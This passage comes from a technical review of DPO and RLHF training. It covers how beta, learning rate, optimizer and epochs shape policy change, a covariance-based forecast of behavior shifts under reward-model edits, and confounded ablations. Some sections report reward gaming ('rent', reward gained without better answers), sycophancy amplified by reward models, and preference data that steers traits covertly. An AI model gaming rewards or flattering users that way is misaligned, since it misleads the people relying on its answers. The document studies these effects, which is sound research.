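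| Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | 0.005, 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.015, 10⁻³ | 1 | 0.030 | 1.8–3.1 |

The gaps are measured from the end of the first epoch onward. In the first three comparisons, the validation losses nearly coincide, but the run with the smaller β reaches a KL several times as large. The ratio of 10 on HelpSteer3 is uncertain because the run with the larger β ended with a KL of only 0.008, and its first estimate was slightly negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the losses differed in the early epochs, so equal ηβ does not guarantee equal losses.

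The UltraFeedback pair, which has four seeds, also differed in behavior, even though the two models' validation losses were too close to tell them apart. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rates against fixed reference answers, the model with β = 0.01 won 48.6% of comparisons after correction for length. The model with β = 0.02, which had stayed closer to the reference model, won 62.4%. The gap was about 14 points with the correction and 20 points without it, which suggests that the two models also wrote answers of different lengths.

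Liao and colleagues found a similar problem with Mistral-7B. Training curves and in-domain validation results looked alike across hyperparameter settings, but scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, varied sharply. Some DPO models scored below the SFT model they started from. Liao and colleagues did not match ηβ, so their result supports the warning about validation metrics but does not test Kruzhilov's explanation.

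Ranking runs by loss can reverse their order if they were trained with different values of β. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches log 2 regardless of what the policy has learned. In one of Kruzhilov's sweeps on HelpSteer3, the model trained with β = 0.015 had the lowest ordinary validation loss, but when he scored every model with β = 1, he found that it had learned the least. Within a single run β is constant, so the loss can still be used to track progress from one epoch to the next.

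### Rewriting the loss

Kruzhilov proposes to subtract log 2 from the DPO loss and divide the result by β:

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2).

Neither operation moves the minimum. The derivative becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −½ for every β, so β controls only how quickly the gradient shrinks as Δ grows. The same stopping argument gives Δ* = (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ), with no dead zone or peak. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 would multiply this stopping margin by five, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary loss at τ = 0.0006.

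Under SGD, the new loss with learning rate βη produces the same updates as the ordinary loss with learning rate η. Kruzhilov trained eight pairs of models on HelpSteer3 to check this. Their length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates averaged 54.7% with the ordinary loss and 55.5% with the new loss, and he found no significant difference on any metric he tested. He does not claim that the new loss trains better models than a well-tuned ordinary loss.

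The rewriting changes how one describes an experiment. In the ordinary description of the UltraFeedback comparison, β doubles and the learning rate halves, so the 14-point gap is a joint effect of the two settings. In the normalized description, both runs have a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and only β differs, so the gap is the effect of β alone. The choice of coding affected main effects in a regression table in the same way.

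### What AdamW cancels

These results come mostly from SGD, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. Multiplying every gradient by β multiplies both quantities by β, so β cancels unless the gradients are so small that a stabilizing constant in the denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default, is no longer negligible.

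Kruzhilov estimated the value of β at which that constant halves the update. At the start of training, it was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF. Both are far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. In his AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, with five seeds each, models with β of 10⁻⁶ or less barely changed from the reference model, while those with β = 10⁻³ showed clear learning.

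But the threshold is proportional to the stabilizing constant, and Khorasani and colleagues set that constant to 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the default. The same choice in the Mamba-2 run would have raised the threshold to about 0.011, which is within the usual range of β. Their models differ too much from Mamba-2 for this to show that β slowed their training, but readers can't rule out that effect when a paper names AdamW without giving the constant.

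When the cancellation works, keeping ηβ constant does not hold the early updates fixed, because doubling β and halving η under AdamW roughly halves the size of the early steps. β still matters because it determines the relative weight of each pair in training. With β = 0.1, a pair at a margin of 0 has about 75 times the weight of a pair at a margin of 50; with β = 0.01, it has only 1.3 times the weight. A large β therefore concentrates training on pairs the policy has not yet learned, and the result depends on which pairs those are. If the policy learns short, simple prompts first, raising β shifts weight toward longer ones, even though the dataset has not changed.

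AdamW also restores the expected order of the runs at ordinary values of β. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on HelpSteer3 with the normalized loss, averaged over four seeds, models learned most with β of 0 or 0.002 and least with β = 0.015. All his experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, on models of 2.7 to 4 billion parameters. The derivative of the loss is the same for any model, but the position of the peak and the thresholds may differ.

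### What an extra epoch changes

Adding a second epoch doubles the number of updates and repeats every pair. It also usually changes the learning rate during the first epoch, because many schedules lower the rate gradually to zero over the planned length of the run. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate after three epochs is near zero in a three-epoch run but about half its maximum in a six-epoch run. The third-epoch checkpoint of a six-epoch run is therefore not equivalent to the result of a complete three-epoch run.

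One of Kruzhilov's comparisons suggests that this difference can be small. On UltraFeedback with β = 0.01, a three-epoch run ended at a KL of 0.63, while the six-epoch runs averaged 0.64 at the same point and reached 0.81 by the sixth epoch. The 0.63 figure comes from a single seed, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Khorasani and colleagues tested a small grid of learning rates and training durations. In each run, they kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up of 20 updates, which removes the schedule from the comparison. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2, at a batch size of 128, for one epoch (52 updates) or two (104). Their losses modify DPO by requiring a larger margin for stronger preferences and dividing by a scale learned for each prompt. The AO variant divides by the scale before subtracting the required margin, and the WR variant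 divides afterward. In the table, reward is the model's average score from a separate reward model minus that of a fixed DPO model, and length is relative to the same DPO model.

| Variant | Learning rate | Reward, 1 epoch | Reward, 2 epochs | Length, 1 epoch | Length, 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AO | 10⁻⁶ | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.965 | 0.984 |
| AO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.967 | 0.974 |
| AO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.958 | 0.996 |
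| WR | 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| WR | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.49 | 0.53 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| WR | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.32 | 0.97 | 0.951 | 0.995 |

In both variants, the second epoch raised the reward at the lowest and highest learning rates and lowered it at the middle one. This looks like an interaction between learning rate and training duration, but if the cause were simply too little or too much training, the second epoch should help at low rates and hurt at high ones. The pattern could plausibly be due to chance, because each configuration had one seed and 224 test prompts, and the 95% intervals for reward extended about one point in either direction for similar models on the same prompts.

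At the highest learning rate, the second epoch lengthened answers by 4% in one variant and 5% in the other. At the two lower rates, it changed answer length by 2% or less. This is consistent with a higher learning rate increasing the effect of each further epoch. But the two variants shared their data, seed and test prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent replications would be.

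The grid also allows a rough test of whether only the total amount of learning matters. The learning rates of all updates, including the warm-up, sum to 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ for one epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ for two epochs at 10⁻⁶. The totals are close, but the one-epoch run had the higher reward in both variants, by 0.26 and 0.67 points. Repeating the data could explain these differences, but they are again within the noise.

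Kruzhilov's HH-RLHF runs show clearer signs of overfitting. With β = 0.005 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, validation loss fell from 0.642 after the first epoch to 0.634 after the second, then rose every epoch to 0.661 after the sixth. KL divergence rose from 2.3 to 4.1 over the same period. With β = 0.015 and a third of the learning rate, validation loss was lowest after the fourth epoch. Each of these runs had one seed. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, the four-seed average loss for β = 0.01 was still close to its minimum after six epochs. Between the third and sixth epochs, that loss fell by only 0.005 while KL rose by more than a quarter, so the extra epochs kept changing the model but did little to improve its fit to the held-out preferences.

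None of these runs started to overfit immediately after the first epoch, and the best stopping point differed between datasets. The HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback runs also differed in model, batch size and learning rate, so the dataset is only one possible cause of that difference.

Separating the effect of repetition from that of additional updates requires changing the dataset. One could compare one epoch on 60,000 pairs with two epochs on a random half of them, with the same batch size and schedule. Both runs would make the same number of updates, but the second would use half as many distinct pairs, each twice. The number of epochs is therefore partly a choice about data, although papers list it among the training settings.

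### The explicit penalty in RLHF

In RLHF, the KL penalty is separate from the reward, and its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference model. In the plain objective, the first update therefore depends on the reward but not on β. Once the policy has moved, a larger β pulls it back more strongly. In DPO, however, the first gradient is proportional to β.

At β = 0, RLHF trains on the reward without a KL penalty, as some of the 2026 recipes for tool-using models do. The ordinary DPO loss becomes log 2 for every policy, so its gradient is zero and the policy doesn't train. Lowering β toward zero therefore removes the KL penalty in RLHF, but in DPO using SGD with a fixed learning rate, it eventually removes the training signal.

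The two methods also differ in that the RLHF penalty covers whatever the policy writes, including kinds of response that no annotator compared, while the DPO loss covers only the two responses in each pair. Kruzhilov explains that DPO's β corresponds to the RLHF penalty weight divided by the scale of the noise in annotators' judgments. The pairs alone cannot separate these two quantities, so a sweep over DPO's β cannot show whether a value suits the desired KL penalty or the reliability of the labels. Finding that β = 0.1 works best in DPO is therefore no reason to use 0.1 as the penalty weight in RLHF.

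### What "the effect of β" can mean

A sweep over β at a fixed learning rate measures the total effect of changing β alone. This effect is well defined, and it is the right one to measure for a developer who plans to change only β. Under SGD, it includes a change in the size of the updates.

The effect of β can also be measured with the initial update size fixed, which under SGD means keeping ηβ constant. In Kruzhilov's formula, this can reverse the direction of the effect. At β = 0.002 and τ = 0.0006, the predicted stopping margin is 424. If β is halved and the learning rate stays the same, the run falls into the dead zone and the predicted margin is zero. If the learning rate doubles to keep ηβ constant, τ halves and the margin rises to 847. Lowering β therefore appears to keep the model close to its reference in the first comparison and to move it further away in the second. At larger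 β, the two effects have the same direction but different sizes. Doubling β from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the margin from 275 to 174 at a fixed learning rate, and to 138 at a fixed ηβ.

Many developers instead retune the learning rate for each β and compare the best models. This shows which β is in the best recipe, but any change in answer length or refusals between those models could come from the new learning rate as well as from β.

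With AdamW, the usual values of β and a small stabilizing constant, the first two effects nearly coincide as long as the learning rate stays fixed, because the optimizer removes β from the update size. Anyone reporting the effect of β therefore needs to state the optimizer, any change to the learning rate, the schedule and the number of updates. Identical settings can still produce stronger training on one dataset than on another, because the sensitivity g depends on the pairs. If a team replaces its preference data but keeps β, η and the number of epochs the same, the policy may move more or less than before for reasons unrelated to what the new labels reward.

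## Does the data set the direction of change and the settings its size?

In the simplest theory of how data and settings combine, the data determine which behaviors increase and which decrease, and the settings determine by how much. If this is right, a developer who saw refusals rise would look for the reason in the data, but could reduce the rise by changing either the data or the settings. The theory follows from the RLHF objective in a few steps. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 54 training runs.

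### From reward to behavior

Let f be a number that describes a response, such as its word count, or 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a weight w = exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior, the reference model, on the evidence in the reward. The average of f under the optimal policy is therefore a weighted average over the reference model's responses:

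E*[f] = E_ref[f · w] / E_ref[w].

Subtracting the reference model's own average gives the change in behavior:

E*[f] − E_ref[f] = Cov_ref(f, w) / E_ref[w].

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to have larger weights. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this identity for any bounded measure of behavior. If r/β is small, w is approximately 1 + r/β and its average is close to 1, so

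E*[f] − E_ref[f] ≈ (1/β) · Cov_ref(f, r).

The covariance is computed across responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. If a reward model raises the scores of all answers to an easy question equally, the increase does not change the policy, because the policy has no effect on which prompts it receives.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with 100, 200, 300 or 400 words, each with probability ¼, and the rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance between length and reward is 12.5. With β = 1, the approximation predicts 12.5 extra words, and the exact formula gives the same figure to one decimal place. With β = 0.1, the approximation predicts 125 extra words, but the exact increase is 99, because the average cannot exceed 400.

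The same argument applies when the reward changes. If r_new replaces r_old, the new optimum is the old one with each probability multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr = r_new − r_old. The behavior changes by about Cov(f, Δr)/β, with the covariance now computed on responses from the old optimum.

A second derivation does not require training to reach the optimum. An idealized update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηA), where η is the step size and the advantage A is the response's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. This has the same form as before, with η in place of 1/β, and subtracting a constant from the reward does not affect the covariance. One update therefore changes the behavior by about η · Cov(f, r). As long as the covariance stays roughly the same, N updates change it by about ηN · Cov(f, r), which does not include β.

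Both derivations lead to the same formula for an edit to the reward:

change in behavior ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr).

Early in training, κ is about the learning rate times the number of updates. At the optimum it is 1/β.

Wang and colleagues connect the two cases by letting the policy move along a single feature, π_θ ∝ π_ref · exp(θf), with a reward of p for each unit of f. A small increase in θ raises the expected reward at a rate of p · Var(f) and the KL penalty at a rate of βθ · Var(f). A natural-gradient update, which measures steps by how much the output distribution changes, divides both by Var(f). So θ grows at the rate η(p − βθ), and after t updates

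θ(t) = (p/β) · (1 − e^(−ηβt)).

The initial speed is ηp and does not depend on β. The final value and the time needed to approach it are both proportional to 1/β, so a larger β makes the policy level off sooner and at a lower value.

### What the formula does and does not separate

Because κ multiplies the covariance, data and settings interact whenever behavior is measured in differences. The invented models with answers of 200, 210, 220 and 320 words fit the formula if their reference model wrote 197.8 words. The old data then add 2.2 words under gentle settings and 12.2 under strong ones, while the new data add 22.2 and 122.2. Strong settings multiply both effects by 5.5, which accounts for the whole 90-word interaction. A large interaction is therefore compatible with the theory, but new data that lengthened answers at one β and shortened them at another would not be, because no positive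 κ could produce both results.

The data also affect the size of the change. Doubling every reward doubles the covariance and has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the policy stays close to its starting point for a long time during training if the reward model gives similar scores to all of the policy's responses. A dataset can therefore produce a small change because its labels barely distinguish between responses, even under settings that allow a large one.

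The size of the change also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no behavior with starting probability p, the change is proportional to p(1 − p). With the same gap in reward and a small r/β, a model that agrees with a user's false claim half the time changes about 25 times as much as one that agrees 1% of the time.

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) found a broader limit of this kind. They trained 20 copies of a small Qwen3 model on 20 different rewards, for properties such as formality and vocabulary diversity. The changes in the policies' log-probabilities varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards. Some differences between rewards evidently produced no difference in behavior, so the direction of change depends on the current policy as well as the data.

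### Changing only the labels

Wang and colleagues tested the formula by changing labels while keeping the prompts, responses and settings the same. They began with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and a reward model of the same size trained on 3,000 preference pairs, both from their group's earlier study, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). They trained the policy with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt, using β = 0.005 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. All later runs started from six policies, each trained for 600 steps with a different random seed.

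The experiment concerned four features that the parents had learned to produce. A typical response contained about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers, while 39% of responses ended with a summary and 3% with a list of external resources. To the original 3,000 pairs, the researchers added 2,397 pairs in which one response was a copy of the other with one feature deleted. They also added 600 pairs that differed by one random sentence, to keep the reward for content stable.

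Every reward model trained on these 5,997 pairs in the same order, and only the labels differed. Each label was a probability. For example, if the original reward model scored a response 1 point above its copy without headers, the unaltered label was σ(1) = 0.73. The researchers added 4 points to this gap to raise the reward for headers, or subtracted 4 to lower it, which changed the label to σ(5) = 0.993 or σ(−3) = 0.05, respectively.

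A placebo reward model was trained on all 5,997 pairs with their labels unaltered. Retraining and the additional pairs could change a policy's behavior by themselves, but both the placebo and the treated reward models had them. Any difference between the treated runs and the placebo run is therefore due to the labels or to chance.

The researchers tested four features at two levels each, using a 2^(4−1) fractional factorial design. It required eight treated reward models instead of the 16 needed for every combination. The levels of the first three features determine the level of the fourth, so the interaction between headers and lists cannot be separated from the one between summaries and resource lists. Each of the six parents first trained for 50 steps with the placebo. Nine runs then branched from each parent's resulting weights, one with the placebo and one with each treated model, and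 continued for 200 steps with the same seed and prompt order. There were 54 runs in total.

The researchers fixed all forecasts before the first run. They sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every parent, scored them with all nine reward models, and calculated how each feature covaried with the change in score. They also computed a rival forecast from the rewards for individual features, which they measured by deleting each feature and recording how far the score fell. The two forecasts agree only if a response's reward is the sum of the rewards for its measured features. This was not true of the original reward model. Deleting headers and bold type lowered a response's score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

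### Twenty of twenty directions

Length grew out of control in two of the eight treated models, and the researchers excluded both from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. There were 24 forecasts for the other six, one for each combination of feature and reward model, and 20 of them had the same sign for all six parents. By steps 160–200, all 20 of these stable forecasts had correctly predicted the direction of change.

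The analysis of the size of changes covered headers, list markers and response length. The covariance forecast explained 82% of the change (95% interval 80% to 88%), meaning that its squared errors added up to 18% of the sum of the squared changes. The rival forecast also predicted all 20 directions correctly but explained only 50% of the change.

The table compares the observed changes with the covariance forecasts. All changes are relative to the placebo, averaged over the six parents, and measured in standard deviations of the feature among responses to the same prompt. "Same" means the researchers did not change the reward for that feature.

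| Reward for headers, lists, summaries, resource lists | Headers: observed (forecast) | List markers: observed (forecast) | Length: observed (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| down, down, down, same | −1.45 (−0.54) | −0.19 (−0.63) | 1.28 (0.62) |
| down, up, down, up | −1.72 (−0.82) | 1.95 (1.92) | 1.54 (1.17) |
| up, down, down, up | 1.02 (1.24) | −0.30 (−0.15) | 1.18 (1.54) |
| up, down, up, same | 0.37 (0.71) | −0.52 (−0.48) | 0.54 (0.72) |
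| up, up, down, same | 1.26 (1.33) | 2.05 (1.66) | 2.01 (1.67) |
| up, up, up, up | 0.51 (0.85) | 0.57 (0.90) | 0.81 (1.03) |

Responses became longer in all six cases, even when the altered labels rewarded less formatting of every kind. Someone who knew only which labels had changed would probably have expected shorter responses in that case. The covariance forecast predicted the increase because it used the retrained model's scores on actual responses. It explained 84% of the change in length, compared with 7% for the rival forecast. For headers, the rival forecast explained 87% of the change and the covariance forecast 71%.

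The values of κ test more directly whether the settings determine size. The researchers fitted one κ per feature after the runs, so these sizes were not pure forecasts. The fitted values were 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length, and a single common value explained 82% as well. The theory predicts a common value for runs with identical settings. But κ was only 3.9 for resource lists, which were rare from the start, so it does not depend on the settings alone.

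Two further experiments fixed more of the theory in advance. The first switched three of the parents to better reward models from the earlier study, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. With κ carried over from the factorial runs, the forecast predicted all seven stable directions correctly and explained 66% of the change. The second repeated the factorial runs on three parents with GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards for the prompt. A forecast adjusted for this division predicted all 22 stable directions correctly and explained 75% of the change.

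Shapira and colleagues found similar evidence on sycophancy. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with a user's false claim and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Because they selected among finished answers without training the model, the result supports the link between reward and direction but doesn't test the learning rate or β.

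### Varying β and training time together

To find out which settings make up κ, Wang and colleagues compared the placebo with a reward model that gives higher rewards for headers and lists. They ran both for 400 steps with three parents and three values of β, for a total of 18 runs. They then counted the formatting elements beyond the placebo's and fitted the counts with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off.

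| β | Final increase (elements per response) | Time constant (steps) | Initial increase per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial increase hardly depended on β, as the theory predicts. The final increase depended on β, but less than expected. Quadrupling β should have cut the final increase to a quarter, or about 1.9 elements, but cut it only to about half. In the factorial runs, the fitted κ of 41 to 49 was also far below the theoretical optimum of 1/β = 200.

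The researchers suggest that something besides the KL penalty limits how much the policy changes, such as the finite size of updates or the clipping of large ones. If this acts like an extra penalty β₀, the final increase is proportional to 1/(β + β₀). The best fit was β₀ = 0.0065, more than the β of 0.005 used in most runs. Raising β from 0.0025 to 0.01 then raises the total penalty only from 0.009 to 0.0165, a factor of 1.8, which is close to the observed ratio of 1.9. However, estimates of β₀ for individual parents ranged from 0.0034 to 0.0186. In a later test, β₀ was 0.0029 after an increase in the reward for formatting and zero after a cut, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

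Whether an ablation of β shows an effect can therefore depend on how long training runs. After 10 steps, the fitted curves give 1.6 extra elements at β = 0.0025 and 1.7 at β = 0.01, which looks like no effect. After 200 steps, they give 7.3 and 3.9.

### Where the division breaks down

Both treated models with runaway length had a higher reward for summaries and a lower reward for headers. By step 200, 48% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's reached the 1,024-token limit, compared with 2–3% with the placebo. Including these two models barely changed the share explained by the covariance forecast, which was 83%, but the limit cuts off the length changes that the forecast is supposed to predict. Six other edits stayed under control with the same settings.

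Even in the six other cases, the ratio of actual to forecast change varied under identical settings. The table shows that headers fell two to three times as much as forecast when their reward was cut, but rose only about 50% to 95% as much as forecast when it was increased.

The clearest failure was in the reward gap, which the researchers call rent. This is the score from the original reward model minus the average score from two stronger ones. A growing gap suggests that the policy is gaining reward without writing better answers. In steps 20–30, the forecast ranked the six edits by their effect on the gap almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical rankings, −1 opposite ones). By steps 160–200, the correlation was −0.77. One edit lowered the reward for headers and summaries and raised it for lists and resource lists. Its gap was 0.029 standard deviations below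 the placebo's at first and 0.232 above it at the end. The data, learning rate and β had not changed, so the number of steps alone reversed the direction of the effect.

The reversal happened again when all reward models started with the same spread of scores, and again under GRPO, but not with the three better reward models. In an exploratory analysis, the late increase in the gap was largest where the policy had accumulated the most KL divergence beyond the placebo. A later experiment only partly supported KL divergence as the explanation. The policy again moved further after a cut in reward than after an equal increase, but its quality did not fall correspondingly.

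That experiment shows why a forecast can stop holding as training continues. The researchers raised or lowered the reward for formatting by the same amount, trained for 400 steps, and recalculated the covariance on the new policies' responses. In the runs with the lowered reward, the incentive to remove formatting grew to 2.08 times its initial value at β = 0.02. At β = 0.005, it changed sign for all three parents, to −2.06 times its initial value, so the same reward model now favored formatting relative to the placebo. The researchers do not know why. This analysis was also exploratory, but it contradicts the idea that the data sets the direction of change and the settings only its size, because β affected which responses the policy wrote, and those responses determined the direction in which the data pushed it next.

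The direction of change can reverse even with a perfect optimizer and a fixed reward, because the first-order formula uses average rewards while the exact one gives extra weight to very high ones. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. In a simpler, invented example, half of a reference model's responses correct a false claim, each with a reward of 1, and the other half agree with it. Of the agreeing responses, 99% have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 10, so their average reward is 0.1. Tuning with β = 5 lowers agreement from 50% to 47%, while β = 1 raises it to 99% because the policy concentrates on the rare agreeing responses with a reward of 10.

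Some settings can also favor one behavior directly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that many open-source implementations divide each response's loss by its length, which changes the relative weight of long and short responses and may itself make responses longer.

The optimizer is another weak point, since both derivations assume idealized updates. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a similar covariance formula for changes in the randomness of a model's output and found only weak correlations from step to step. It suggests this may be because the theory assumes SGD, while a different optimizer is used in practice. Wang and colleagues averaged over longer windows and compared each run with a placebo, which probably removed much of the noise in single steps.

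### What carries over to DPO

Wang and colleagues did not test DPO, but part of the theory applies to it. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_c and π_r:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x))^(1/β).

This is the RLHF optimum with log(π_c/π_r) as the reward. To first order, a behavior changes by 1/β times its covariance with that log-ratio, so the data again determine the direction. But real DPO runs mostly train on pairs labeled only once, and this formula does not describe where they stop.

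The early effect of β also depends on the optimizer. Wang and colleagues found that β does not affect the initial response. This cannot hold for DPO with plain SGD, where Kruzhilov confirmed that β scales the first update. It may hold under AdamW, which usually removes this scaling.

DPO can also change behavior in a direction that the reward alone would not predict. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts with equal probabilities and has a single adjustable parameter, which can make A more likely only by making B less likely. If most of the pairs compare A with C, DPO raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, the best response. If most compare A with B, it does the opposite. RLHF with the correct reward would favor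 B in either case. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for a large β, the reward sets the direction of RLHF's change to the policy, and the size of the change is proportional to 1/β.

Even with billions of parameters, real language models cannot adjust every response independently. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds a similar sensitivity when annotators disagree. In one example, raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. The direction of change in DPO therefore depends on how often each comparison occurs as well as on which response people prefer.

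Experiments with real models show that preference data can steer behavior in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), models tuned on one set of labels preferred a target animal more often than control models did, and models tuned on the swapped labels preferred it less often. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used pairs selected by how much an instruction such as "be extremely sycophantic" raised a teacher model's preference for the chosen response. The selected pairs appeared unrelated to sycophancy, yet DPO on them increased the targeted trait more than DPO on a random subset did. A developer who reads a dataset and finds nothing suspicious therefore cannot rule out the data as the cause.

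The evidence that β can reverse a behavior in DPO is weaker. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B at 13 values of β with the same 200-step recipe. In the main run, the model favored the correct answers to logic questions, on average, only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. But the test had just three questions, and the result at some values of β depended on the random seed. A positive or negative score also does not show whether tuning raised or lowered the score from the starting model's.

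Pollanen also found that 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01 gave worse logic scores than 200 steps at β = 0.01 alone, over five seeds. He attributes this to the earlier training at a higher β, but the first model also trained for twice as many steps. Separating the two explanations would require a run of 400 steps at β = 0.01.

If a behavior moves in an unexpected direction after a short DPO run that stays close to its reference model, it is reasonable to suspect the data first. There is less reason to do so after a long run, since even in Wang and colleagues' RLHF experiments, changing the number of steps was enough to reverse an effect.

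## What do published ablations vary, and what do they leave confounded?

An ablation changes one part of a training recipe and measures the effect on the model. Separating the effect of the preference data from that of the hyperparameters requires testing all four combinations of two datasets and two hyperparameter settings. But published ablations often vary only the data or only the hyperparameters, and some also unintentionally change the number of training updates.

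Six papers show how this happens. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 preference datasets. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which was then the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Both tuned models of the Llama 2 generation. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues built 21 preference datasets from the same prompts.

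The other three are from 2026. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li compared training algorithms at several model sizes. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues trained a model on one preference objective and then on another. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

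The table covers their experiments with DPO and its variants.

| Study | Preference data | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Runs per configuration | Data crossed with settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 14 datasets of 6,949 to 500,000 pairs | 0.01 (three values in a pilot) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (three values in a pilot) | 3 | 1 reported | Perhaps in the pilot, but without published scores |
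| Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, full or helpfulness part only; SafeRLHF, three degrees of filtering | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on full HH-RLHF and a coding task; otherwise 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 (1 for code) | 1 reported | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | 21 ways of choosing pairs, for each of 4 models | 0.01 or 0.1, depending on the model | 3 × 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁷, depending on the model | 1 | 1 reported | No |
| Li | One source, grade-school math | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 1 to 5 | No |
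| Bhandari and colleagues | 4 datasets with 2 objectives each, in both orders | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 per objective | 1 | No |
| Feng and Yang | One set of pairs for classification, three for sonnets | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for classification; 0.2 for sonnets | Three values for classification, one for sonnets | Up to 10 for classification, 8 for sonnets | 1 | No |

None of the six papers reports scores for two preference datasets at several values of β or the learning rate with everything else held fixed. Xu and colleagues come closest. They varied β on both a dialogue dataset and a coding task, but the two tasks also used different starting models and outcome measures.

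### Settings tuned on one dataset and reused on others

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and trained one DPO model on each of 14 datasets. They scored every model on 11 benchmarks covering factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They chose β and the learning rate in pilot experiments on two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, testing β at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸. The middle value of each worked best, and they used that combination for every dataset.

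A complete pilot would have had 18 cells (two datasets × three values of β × three learning rates), enough to show whether the two datasets needed different settings. The paper reports only the best combination.

UltraFeedback, one of the two pilot datasets, scored highest. Two versions of it took first and second place, with average scores of 61.0 and 60.3, compared with 56.8 for the model before preference tuning. Nectar, which was not in the pilot, came third with 59.2. Some of UltraFeedback's lead may therefore come from settings that happen to suit it. A few more runs on Nectar could have tested this.

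The number of updates also varied with dataset size, because training ran for three epochs on every dataset. At equal batch sizes, the largest dataset produced 72 times as many updates as the smallest. Ivison and colleagues later cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, to compare DPO with PPO. Comparing the DPO results from before and after the cut shows how much dataset size mattered.

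| Dataset | Full size | Truthfulness, full | Truthfulness, cut | Average, full | Average, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 56.2 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

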